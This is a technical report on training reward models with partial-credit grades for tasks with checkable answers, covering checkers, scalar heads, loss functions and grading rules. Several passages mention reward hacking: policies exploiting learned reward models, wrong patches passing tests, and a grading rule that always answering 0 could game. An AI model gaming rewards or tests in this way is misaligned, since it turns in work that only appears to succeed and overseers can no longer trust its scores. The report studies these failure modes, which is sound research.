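# Training reward models on partial-credit scores for tasks with checkable answers

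## Reward models, checkable tasks and partial credit

A reward model is a language model with a small added layer that converts its last internal state into one number, a rating of an answer to a problem. Developers use these ratings to choose among several answers to the same question and to guide the training of another model. Most reward models learn from people's preferences between answers. Some learn instead from problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums, equations and programming exercises. Their training labels are usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This report covers a variant in which a wrong answer can receive a score between 0 and 1. A near miss, meaning a wrong answer that is close to right by some stated measure, might receive 0.8 instead of 0.

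### Policies, checkers and scores

The model that writes the answers is the *policy*. Each complete answer sampled from it is a *rollout*, and because sampling involves chance, ten rollouts on one problem may end in several different answers. A *checker* is a program that grades an answer by rule: it extracts the final number and compares it with a known solution, or it runs submitted code against tests. (Many papers call the checker a verifier. Some give the reward model that name too, which makes the literature harder to read than it needs to be.)

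A score from either source can be used for *best-of-N*, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. It can also be used for *reinforcement learning*, which trains the policy over many rounds to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of learned scorers for code, names the same two uses and warns that a scorer's accuracy on the standard offline test only weakly predicts its success in them.

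*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, writes the checker's score as $r = V(x, y, y^*)$, where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the rollout, $y^*$ is the answer key or test suite, and $r$ is 0 or 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, samples a group of rollouts on one problem, subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The policy update therefore depends on how each rollout's score compares with the others in its group.

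### Four answers to one sum

Take the sum 17 × 24 + 9, whose answer is 417, and suppose that four rollouts end in four different numbers.

| Answer | How it arises | Distance from 417 | Right-or-wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 17 × 24 = 408, then 408 + 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 418 | right method, off by one at the end | 1 | 0 |
| 399 | 408 − 9: subtracted the 9 | 18 | 0 |
| 561 | 24 + 9 = 33, then 17 × 33: added before multiplying | 144 | 0 |

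The last column gives 418, 399 and 561 the same score. Four answers make six pairs, and the labels rank only the three pairs that contain 417. Under GRPO the group average is 0.25, so (before the division) 417 gets +0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25, however it went wrong. If the policy never reaches 417, every score and every difference from the average is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Gupta and Joshi note that such uniform groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes.

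Partial credit would fill in the missing order, but that order depends on the grading rule, and it isn't obvious which order is right. Numerical distance puts 418 first and 561 last. A teacher who reads the working might mark 399 above 561 because its working contains the correct product, or might prefer 561 because both of its calculations are correct and were only done in the wrong order.

A reward model trained only on 0s and 1s also outputs fractions, but a 0.3 from it means that roughly three in ten answers of this kind are right, which is different from partial credit. The answer 418 has no chance of being right, so an ideal estimator of correctness scores it 0, while an ideal estimator of numerical closeness scores it just under 1. These two ideal scores differ most on near misses. Grading by closeness is therefore a less faithful record of correctness, and it has to be defended on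 the grounds that real reward models are far from ideal, and that ranking the wrong answers helps them learn more from the same data or gives a policy that always fails a signal it can improve on.

Two questions recur throughout this subject. The first is whether that defence holds and giving wrong answers partial credit makes a better reward model. The second is what the model learns when every training problem has a closed-form answer, meaning here any short, exact answer that a program can check. It might learn to judge reasoning, or it might learn to work out the answer itself and compare. No large published study seems to have tried the exact recipe, in which a single numerical output is fitted by regression to partial-credit scores for near misses on synthetic problems, so most of the evidence comes from designs that share some part of it.

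### The origin in grade-school mathematics

The idea of training a model to predict a checker's verdict goes back to OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems written by people, 7,500 of them for training. The team trained a policy on the problems for two passes, stopping early because longer training made its solutions too alike. They then sampled 100 solutions per training problem, about 750,000 in all, and labelled each one by its final answer alone. A second model learned from these labels to predict whether a solution was correct. At test time, the policy wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the second model picked one.

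This system, whose two models had 6 billion parameters each, slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems without a reward model. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the gain was about as large as that from a 30-fold increase in model size. The comparison somewhat favors the smaller system, which wrote 100 solutions to each problem while the large model wrote one, but the result still showed that a model can learn a useful score from labels based only on whether final answers match.

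Several of the paper's less-quoted findings are more relevant to the two questions. The reward model did not help when there were few training problems, and Cobbe and colleagues suggested that it overfitted to the correct answers before it learned general signs of good reasoning. Sampling more solutions helped up to about 400 per problem and then hurt, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly. (Pushing a score up until true quality levels off or falls is called over-optimisation.) A small reward model paired with a large policy did much better than the reverse, so they suspected that the reward model often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". A solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct.

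Despite its age, this design resembles the partial-credit recipe. It outputs a single number and is trained with a regression loss, the squared error against the label. But its labels are all 0 or 1 rather than graded, and its problems come from people rather than a generator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on this kind of training, traces outcome reward models back to this design. The literature has used that term since 2022 for models that rate a whole answer by its result, while process reward models rate each step.

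### Why learn a score that a program can compute

The main reason to use a reward model instead of a checker is that the checker $V(x, y, y^*)$ needs the answer key $y^*$, while a reward model needs only the problem $x$ and the answer $y$. Developers have the key for their training problems, but users usually ask questions because they don't know the answer. The running example doesn't show this difficulty because a calculator gives 417 immediately. For a word problem about how much food five dogs eat in a week, somebody has to solve the problem before a program can compare numbers.

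Without an answer key, one can use a learned scorer or sample many answers and take the most common. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) compared the two on GSM8K, with solutions written as short programs, by measuring how often the top-ranked of 64 candidates was right. The majority vote scored 83.3%, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters 87.1%, and a checker with the key 98.0%. The reward model was therefore about four points better than the vote and eleven points worse than the checker. On two sets of programming exercises outside its training data, this model beat the vote on one and lost to it on the other. The paper's reward models output a single number, but they were trained on pairs of right and wrong programs, without grades.

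Another reason to use a reward model on checkable tasks is speed, which Orlanski and colleagues set out to study. Their full test suites for CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, checked about 3 programs a second. On hardware of roughly equal price, the 1.5-billion-parameter reward model scored about 23 and a smaller one about 52. But the larger model's accuracy was only 6.3%, against 20.7% for the full tests. Running a single test per program and voting among the best gave 15.7% at about 132 programs a second, which was both faster and more accurate than the reward model alone. The reward model worked best as a second stage. Ten tests followed by the reward model reached 18.1%, against 17.1% for ten tests and a vote. That gain is real but small, and speed is a weaker reason to use a reward model where even a few tests are quick to run.

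In the same experiments, the reward models ranked many wrong programs too high. These were typically near misses, programs with a small error that left the overall structure intact. Training on partial-credit scores could teach the reward models to tell near misses from correct programs, but a rule that awards a near miss 0.9 could just as well teach them to rate it highly.

The remaining reason is to rank attempts. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, worked with software agents, which are programs built on language models that repair a code base over many steps. Tests for such repairs are often missing or badly matched to the task, and a pass-or-fail result cannot rank two failed attempts or two successful ones. When their reward model chose among 32 attempts per task, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 51.6% to 62.0% for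 one policy and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one. Adding the reward model's score to reinforcement learning gained about 3 points over using tests alone. The tests that define success here can also pass wrong repairs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, for 28.5% of sampled tasks, an attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

Shum and colleagues used pass-or-fail labels to train their model to output a "yes" or "no" token, and took the relative probability of "yes" as the score. They describe this score as fine-grained, and it does vary continuously between 0 and 1, but a fractional score here is an estimate of correctness. Their work shows that hard labels (0 or 1) can produce a useful ranking, so any case for graded labels has to show that they produce a better one.

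### Where learned scorers remain in use

Most training on reasoning problems now uses the checker's score directly instead of fitting a reward model to it. DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made this approach popular. Its first model, R1-Zero, was trained on checkable problems with one reward for correct final answers and another for the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI left out learned reward models for reasoning because it had observed that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them to keep up takes computing power and complicates the rest of the training process.

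By 2026, using a checker's output directly as the reward had become the default. Gupta and Joshi report that most open reasoning models rely on rewards from a checker. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical reason for this choice. Every training prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check, so the developers never had to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". *ReSyn* (2026) applies the same method to synthetic problems, each of which comes with its own checker. Lambert calls outcome reward models a relatively niche area. Training one on checkable problems therefore departs from current practice, at least where the answer key is available.

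Checkers also make errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject some 7 to 14% of right ones, often over notation. One audited checker unintentionally gave full credit to any answer that was off by one once the reference answer reached 10,000. It would reject 418 when the reference was 417, but accept 10,418 when the reference was 10,417.

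Learned reward models are still used where rules can't score the output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable wherever possible and using learned models for open-ended helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* also used learned models, one for helpfulness and another for safety. Its last stage of reinforcement learning used the preference-based score only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on it for longer risked the policy exploiting it.

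Model-based graders are also useful when answers come in awkward formats. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used rule-based checkers for logic and code but language models as graders for science and mathematics, and found them 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based library. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based grader matters most when answers are hard to check by rule, and much less when they are plain numbers. These graders usually compare an answer with a reference, so they can replace a rule-based checker but still need an answer key. Models are also still used to select outputs when there is no key. For example, one pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) generates informal proofs, filters them by self-verification, and passes the remaining ones to a formal prover as guidance.

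Partial credit already has some limited use. For written research reports, *Step 3.5 Flash* has a language model mark each requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) argues that graders which write out their reasoning still end with a yes or no, which is too coarse a signal for reinforcement learning. It trains such a grader to give continuous scores by breaking the judgement into finer parts. Both use a model that writes its verdict in words, whereas the recipe examined here takes a number directly from the network's output.

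## How a language model is turned into a reward model

A language model's *backbone*, which holds most of its parameters, turns a text into lists of numbers. A final layer turns the last list into a probability for every word that could come next. Developers make a reward model by replacing that final layer with a small one that outputs a rating, which takes only a few lines of code. The rating's meaning depends on how much of the backbone they retrain and on the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces.

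### From word probabilities to one number

Suppose a rollout on 17 × 24 + 9 ends in 418. The program joins the problem and the rollout into one sequence and splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The backbone computes a *hidden state* for each token, a vector of $D$ numbers. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, $D$ is 4,096. An ordinary language model multiplies this state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives one score per possible next token. A reward model has a single row $w$ instead, plus a constant $b$:

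$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the state at the last token of the answer and $r$ is the reward. This small layer is called the *scalar head* and would have 4,097 parameters on Qwen3-8B. These parameters usually start at random values, so $r$ is meaningless before training.

The head uses the last token because these models compute each token's state only from that token and the ones before it, so only the last state can depend on the whole text. The state at "17", for example, can't depend on a "418" that comes later. Lambert's sample code finds the last real token instead of using the final position, because programs pad short texts with blank tokens to make all the texts in a batch the same length. Scoring takes one pass through the network, without generating any text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same construction and gives model sizes from 350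 million to 70 billion parameters.

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different design, a head with two layers. Many published equations leave out $b$ because it cancels whenever the loss compares two answers. It matters when grades are on a fixed scale, because $b$ can match the average grade while $w$ accounts for the differences.

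### How much of the backbone to train

The backbone can be a *base* model, which has learned only to continue text, or an *instruction-tuned* one, which has been further trained to answer requests. There is little direct evidence on which is better. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement, then tested them on reworded replies. A dividing line fitted to the original replies also separated all the reworded pairs when the backbone was instruction-tuned, and about 97% when it was a base model. That is a small difference on an easy task. For sums, the backbone's training in mathematics probably matters more, because the head can use only what the state contains. Montgomery and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a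 larger model's worked reasoning.

Developers then decide which parameters to train. *Full fine-tuning* trains all of them. *Low-rank fine-tuning* keeps each large matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. This saves memory but limits how much training can change the hidden states.

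The extreme choice is to freeze the backbone and train only the head. The blogger kalomaze did this with Qwen3-8B in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, using pairs of answers that differed in whether they admitted ignorance appropriately. A direct linear map from 4,096 numbers to one did not train reliably. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix whose outputs were summed and multiplied by 0.01 did train reliably, and it ranked every pair in the dataset correctly. The two designs can represent exactly the same functions, because a sum of linear functions is itself linear, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. This is one person's experiment on a task unrelated to arithmetic, but it suggests that a linear head's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing from the states.

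A frozen backbone also makes it easy to see how learning spreads from one answer to another. Take one training step with squared error on an answer that has state $h$, prediction $r$ and grade $s$. With learning rate $\eta$, the score of some other answer with state $h'$ changes by

$$\Delta r' = 2\eta\,(s - r)\,(h \cdot h' + 1).$$

If the backbone produces nearly identical states for 417 and 418, the head cannot separate the two answers. A training step that raises the score for 417 towards 1 raises the score for 418 by almost the same amount, and a later step on 418 lowers both. Training the whole backbone can move the two states apart, but it also makes memorising the training answers easier. Lambert reports that most developers train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

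### A score at every token or only at the last

Cobbe and colleagues' original reward model predicted the label after every token of a solution. According to Lambert, they thought this would encourage the model to judge the reasoning throughout. Their head was even smaller than the one above, with a single gain and a single bias applied to the output of the existing final layer. They trained the network on next-word prediction at the same time, but later work mostly dropped that objective. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a later OpenAI paper, kept the per-token predictions without the next-word training.

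In per-token training, every token of the answer has the final grade as its target. At the token "408" in "17 × 24 = 408", the network's input doesn't include the rest of the rollout, so training moves its prediction towards the average grade of rollouts that begin this way. This makes the network close to a *value function*, which reinforcement learning uses to estimate the final score from a partial answer. Lambert's distinction is that a value function learns from the current policy's own rollouts, while an outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled answers. Value functions normally have a scalar head and learn by regression, so the network and loss examined here are standard for value functions, though the source of the grades is unusual.

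A per-token model still needs a rule for turning its predictions into one score per answer, such as taking the last prediction or averaging them all. The choice makes almost no difference for a rollout that is just "418". It matters for long solutions, where per-token training gives many more targets but assigns the final grade to early steps that may have been correct.

### Four losses and a grade of 0.5

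A linear head can output 1.07 or −0.2 even when every grade lies between 0 and 1. Developers can prevent this by passing the output $r$ through the sigmoid function, $p = \sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes which answer best-of-N selects, but it changes the gaps between them.

The four common losses treat a grade of 0.5 differently. In the table, $s$ is the grade, $q_k$ is the predicted probability of score bin $k$, $t_k$ is the target for that bin, and $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the better and worse answers in a pair.

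| Loss | Formula | Effect of a grade of 0.5 | Is the scale fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $(r-s)^2$ | moves $r$ to 0.5 | yes |
| Cross-entropy, fractional target | $-s\ln p-(1-s)\ln(1-p)$ | moves $p$ to 0.5, so $r$ to 0 | yes |
| Cross-entropy over bins | $-\sum_k t_k \ln q_k$ | moves all probability to the 0.5 bin | yes, by the bins' values |
| Bradley–Terry | $-\ln\sigma(r_c-r_r)$ | ranks the answer below a 1 and above a 0 | no |

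Cross-entropy is the usual loss for right-or-wrong labels, and it works unchanged for fractional grades. Its slope with respect to $r$ is $p - s$, which is zero exactly when the prediction equals the grade. With a fractional grade, the loss is still above zero at that point. For a grade of 0.5, its minimum is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so a perfect prediction can look like a failure in a training log.

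Squared error works well with a plain linear head but less well after a sigmoid, where its slope with respect to the logit becomes $2(p-s)\,p(1-p)$. The worst mistakes then produce very small corrections. If a correct answer has $p = 0.01$, the slope is about −0.02, roughly fifty times smaller in magnitude than the cross-entropy slope of −0.99.

Score bins replace the single row $w$ with one row per bin, for instance five rows for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A softmax turns the five outputs into probabilities, and the final score is the average of the bin values weighted by those probabilities. The probabilities distinguish an answer that certainly deserves 0.5 from one that is equally likely to deserve 0 or 1, even though both average 0.5. One drawback is that the loss depends only on the probability of the correct bin. If the correct score is 1, the loss is the same whether the remaining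 probability goes to 0 or to 0.75. *Z-Reward* (2026) uses predicted score distributions to rate generated images, but it obtains them from a model that reasons before scoring, and it then trains a faster scorer to reproduce them.

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, which sets the probability that one answer beats another to $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. This loss uses the order of the grades but not the size of the gaps between them, so grades of 1, 0.5 and 0 produce the same three pairs as grades of 1, 0.9 and 0. One remedy is to subtract a margin from $r_c - r_r$, and the margin could be the difference in grades. Meta used margins for Llama 2, but Lambert reports that it removed them for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

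Ties are also hard to handle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of any outcome for "equally good" among the model's limitations, and a coarse grading rule gives many answers the same grade of 0.5. The simplest option is to leave tied pairs out. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the probabilities of every strict order consistent with the tie. For two tied answers alone, that sum is $\sigma(d) + \sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is their score difference. The sum always equals 1, so the tie by itself provides no training signal. It affects training only when the list contains other answers ranked above or below the tied ones.

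Adding the same constant to all the scores for one problem doesn't change any of the pairwise probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this constant can differ from problem to problem, so a score of 2.3 on one sum can't be compared with a score of 1.1 on another. When the better answer always wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap between scores grows, so it doesn't fix the size of the gap either. Montgomery and colleagues added a penalty on squared scores, which keeps the scores near zero but doesn't give them a meaning.

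The constant and scale of the scores don't affect best-of-N, which compares answers to the same problem, or GRPO, which removes both when it adjusts scores within each group. A cut-off, such as discarding every answer below 0.5, does need a fixed scale. So does weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all rollouts that share a final answer. If 10 were added to every score, the most common answer would nearly always win the vote, regardless of what the reward model had learned.

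### Why squared error predicts the average grade

Let $S$ be the grade of an answer and let $h$ stand for everything the network can tell from the text. The problem and the answer together determine $S$ completely, since 17 × 24 + 9 has only one value. But a network that can't do the sum will map many answers with different grades to the same $h$, and it has to give all of them the same score $r$. Write $m = \mathbb{E}[S \mid h]$ for their average grade. The expected loss is then

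$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-S)^2 \mid h\big] = (r-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(S \mid h).$$

The cross term disappears because $S - m$ averages to zero. The variance doesn't depend on $r$, so the best output is $r = m$, the average grade. Cross-entropy with fractional targets gives the same prediction, because its slope $p - S$ averages to zero at $p = m$. Both results assume enough data and a network flexible enough to output the average for each $h$. A linear head on a frozen backbone gives only the closest linear fit.

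Take a set of answers that look alike to the network. Half are right and have grade 1, a quarter are near misses with grade 0.5, and a quarter are wrong with grade 0. The model outputs

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.625$$

for every one of them, including the wrong ones. The remaining error, a variance of 0.172, will not go away however long training lasts. Right-or-wrong labels would have produced 0.5 for the same answers. Partial credit has raised the score of the whole group without separating anything in it, and the new number is harder to interpret. An output of 0.5 meant that half of such answers are right, while 0.625 could equally describe a group in which five in eight are right and the rest are hopeless.

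Suppose the network can identify the plainly wrong answers, perhaps because the last digit is impossible, but still can't tell 417 from 418. It then gives the wrong answers 0 and gives the right answers and near misses the same score, 0.625/0.75, or about 0.83. Only a network that can work out 417, or find the mistake in the written steps, can output the 1, 0.5 and 0 that the grading rule assigns. A model with five score bins would do slightly better in the first case because it could output the full mixture of a half, a quarter and a quarter, but it couldn't tell the answers apart either.

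### A scalar head or the model's own word probabilities

A language model can also rate answers with no new layer. Any trained language model defines a reward

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. An answer scores well if training has made it more probable. Razin and colleagues call this an implicit reward model and asked why it tends to generalize worse than a scalar head. They trained both kinds on the same pairs, with the same backbones and the same Bradley–Terry loss.

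One existing explanation was that before an implicit model can score answers, it must learn to write correct ones, which is often harder. The team tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. These routes are hard to find but easy to check. Starting from a billion-parameter model, they trained both kinds of reward model on pairs of one true cycle and one false one. On new networks, the scalar head ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit model 99.3%, yet the implicit model could not produce a single correct cycle. A model can therefore learn to check answers it can't generate. That is encouraging for reward models on checkable tasks, but it carries over only partly to arithmetic, because checking a bare 418 means working out 17 × 24 + 9, whereas a route can be checked by following its connections.

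Razin and colleagues favor an explanation based on wording. When the backbone is frozen, the effect of a training step on a scalar head's score for a new answer depends only on hidden states, which tend to encode meaning. For the implicit model, the effect also depends on the exact tokens, so raising the score of one answer can lower the score of another that means the same thing in different words. In the test with reworded replies, the scalar head stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit model fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing.

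Larger experiments used six backbones of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The figures below are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
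| Mathematics | another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The scalar head keeps its advantage when the wording changes, but not when the subject does. In the last row, both kinds of model score close to chance. Training on mathematics brought them to 97% on mathematics but didn't measurably improve them on chat or code. These models were trained on preferred and rejected answers without grades, so the table doesn't show how graded targets would affect the results.

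The wording result may also not apply to near misses. Two correct solutions in different words should get the same score, and a scalar head seems good at that. But a near miss can differ from the correct answer by a single digit, as 417 does from 418, and a hidden state that captures the gist of a solution could easily lose that difference.

### Scalar heads and models that reason before scoring

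The network that output 0.625 couldn't do the sum in one pass. A *generative reward model* can write out its working before it gives a verdict, so it could compute 417 first and then compare. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025) report the clearest published result in its favor in *Kimi k1.5*. They trained a scalar-head model and a reasoning model to grade mathematics answers, each on about 800,000 examples. In manual spot checks, the scalar model was right about 84.4% of the time and the reasoning model 98.5%. Both models were given the reference answer, so they only had to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. That is easier than judging an answer without a key, and the result is weak evidence about which design handles partial credit better.

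Lee and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using the same 4-billion-parameter backbone and 43,201 training prompts for each model. About a third of the prompts were in mathematics. They measured how well each model's ranking matched the true ranking using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. On held-out mathematics problems, the scalar head scored 0.606. The model that wrote out its reasoning and then a score as text scored 0.541 with reinforcement learning and 0.398 without it, so reasoning first did not make up for a worse way of expressing the score.

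The team's own system combines the two approaches and did better than either. A generator writes an evaluation of all the candidate answers, and a scalar head then scores each answer from the hidden state just before the place where its written score would appear. Training rewards the generator when its text makes the head's ranking more accurate. This system reached 0.685 on mathematics, against 0.677 for a version that trained the two parts on separate objectives. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the scalar head reasoning to use, and little came from the new training method. *Think, then Score* (2026) reports a related advantage in rating videos. Its separate scoring module can distinguish clips that receive identical written scores from generative models. This is useful for partial credit because a written verdict with few possible values will often give a near miss the same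 score as a right answer.

Lambert finds that generative reward models score lower than scalar ones on standard reward-model tests, while *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says that generative models generalize more robustly to unfamiliar data. The tests and training sets differ so much that both claims could be true.

A scalar head takes far less computation than a reasoning checker. Montgomery and colleagues compared their 1.5-billion-parameter scalar-head model with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning checker, on AIME 2025. Scoring 32 candidate solutions with the scalar head added 2% to the computation needed to write them. One round of checks by Heimdall took about 76 times as much computation as the scalar head, more than writing the solutions. Picking the scalar head's top-rated solution out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, below the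 66.6% of a simple majority vote, but using its scores to weight the vote raised accuracy to 68.8%. When both methods had 13.8 minutes, combining scalar scores with voting beat Heimdall by up to 15.3 points, mainly because it left more time to sample solutions. Heimdall was more accurate only when the time limit exceeded about 22 minutes.

A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test may not provide a better training signal. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares judges that reason before naming the better of two stories with judges that name it immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But policies trained on the immediate judges' preferences reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings. When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters,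 the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961.

Those ratings came from a learned evaluator that was itself an immediate judge, and a smaller check with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, and neither had a scalar head. Creative writing has no answer key, so the reversal may well not carry over to sums, where a judge can work out that the answer is 417 and check a response against it.

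## How partial credit is turned into a number

A regression loss trains a reward model to predict the grade $s$ in its training data, so the output estimates whatever the grading rule measures. Right-or-wrong labels leave developers little to decide, but for partial credit they must choose what a wrong answer can be close to, such as the correct number, formula or method, or eventual success. Most published grading rules come from work that used the grades directly as rewards or test scores, and only a few studies trained a model on them.

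### Distance between numbers

The simplest rules use the relative error $d = |x - x^*|/|x^*|$, where $x$ is the submitted number and $x^*$ the correct one. *M2-Reasoning* (2025), a report on a model that answers questions about images and videos, turns this into a grade with exponential decay:

$$s = \gamma e^{-\lambda d}$$

The developers set $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, so 418 scores $e^{-2/417}$, or 0.995, while 399 scores 0.917 and 561 scores 0.501. They used the rule only for questions such as the size of a room, where exact matches are rare and an untrained model makes rough guesses. They kept scores of 0 and 1 for mathematics. This division makes sense because 4.1 metres is a useful estimate of a 4-metre distance, but 418 is simply a wrong answer to a mathematics problem whose answer is 417.

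*CADENCE* (Jha and Kumar, 2026) applies numerical distance to school mathematics. Its formula, $1/(1+d)$, falls more slowly than exponential decay and is multiplied by a separate weight for wrong answers. Before that weight is applied, 561 gets 0.743. An answer of 0 gets 0.5 whenever the correct answer is 1 or more, compared with 0.135 under exponential decay, so a policy could get half the available partial credit by always answering 0. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) uses a much stricter quadratic curve that reaches zero at a relative error of 2%. Under that rule, 418 keeps nearly all of its credit, but 399, which is 4.3% off, gets none.

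With relative error, the same mistake also loses more credit when the correct answer is small. Miscounting by one and writing 4 instead of 3 scores 0.513 under the exponential rule, about the same as an answer of 561 that is off by 144.

### Distance between expressions and programs

Many answers in physics are formulas, and two formulas have no obvious numerical distance. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, a set of 500 physics problems for testing language models, compare formulas as trees whose nodes are operations, symbols and numbers. Their program counts the fewest nodes one must insert, delete or replace to turn the correct tree into the submitted one, with a discount for moving large blocks. It divides that count by the size of the correct tree to get $r$, and then sets

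$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100 & r = 0 \\ 60 - 100r & 0 < r < 0.6 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In one of their problems, the correct answer for the tension in a string is $2mg + 4mv_0^2/l$. That expression has 14 nodes when written as a sum of two products. An answer with a 2 in place of the 4 needs one replacement, so $r = 1/14$ and the score is about 53. An answer with $v_0^3$ in place of $v_0^2$ also needs one replacement and gets the same score, even though its second term no longer has units of force. The rule measures how much of the formula must change and doesn't check whether the result makes physical sense.

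Even so, Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 problems scored this way distinguish between models as well as about 1,500 problems scored right or wrong. That estimate is for scores averaged over a whole test, which is an easier use of grades than ranking two answers to one problem. *CMPhysBench* (2025) extends the method to intervals, tuples and equations, but this doesn't help with the running example. The number 417 is a tree with a single node, so every wrong number has $r = 1$ and scores 0.

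Programs are trees too. *DHRCL* (2026), a method for training code-writing models, removes comments, renames variables consistently, and computes

$$s = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance between } A \text{ and } B}{|A| + |B|}\right),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two trees and $|A|$ and $|B|$ their numbers of nodes. A program that Python can't parse gets 0. The training combines this grade with rewards for running the code.

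Similarity to a reference solution is risky as the only measure. *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two attempts at bubble sort. One copies the reference solution but has an equals sign where the comparison should be, so it doesn't run. The other uses different names and an early exit, and it sorts correctly. BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping text, gives the broken program 0.961 and the working one 0.204. CodeBLEU, which also compares syntax and data flow, gives them 0.884 and 0.265. A reward model fitted to grades like these would learn to prefer near copies of the reference, including broken ones.

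### Shares of tests, requirements and steps

Another family of rules splits the task into $n$ parts and grades the share that succeed:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. For code, the parts are unit tests, so a program that passes 8 of 10 gets 0.8. *Chain of Grounded Objectives* (2025) uses the share of tests passed as an evaluation metric and squares it to put more weight on nearly complete programs, so the same program gets 0.64.

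For written instructions, the parts are requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for exactly three bullets, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel". A reply that meets two of these three requirements gets 2/3. For examination questions, the parts are sub-questions. *StructVRM* (2025) averages the blanks within each sub-question and then averages the sub-questions. If one sub-question has a single blank, filled correctly, and another has four blanks with one correct, the grade is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. Counting the share of all blanks that are correct would give 0.4, so the score depends on how the task is divided into parts.

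Strict success is the product of the $c_i$, which is 0 if any $c_i$ is 0. Dash and colleagues call the difference between the average and the product the relaxation gap, and in the Paris case it is the full 2/3. The gap can be large in practice. In the main test set that Dong and colleagues built, programs passed 17.9% of their tests on average, but only 0.11% of programs passed them all, so nearly all the credit goes to programs that fail at least one test.

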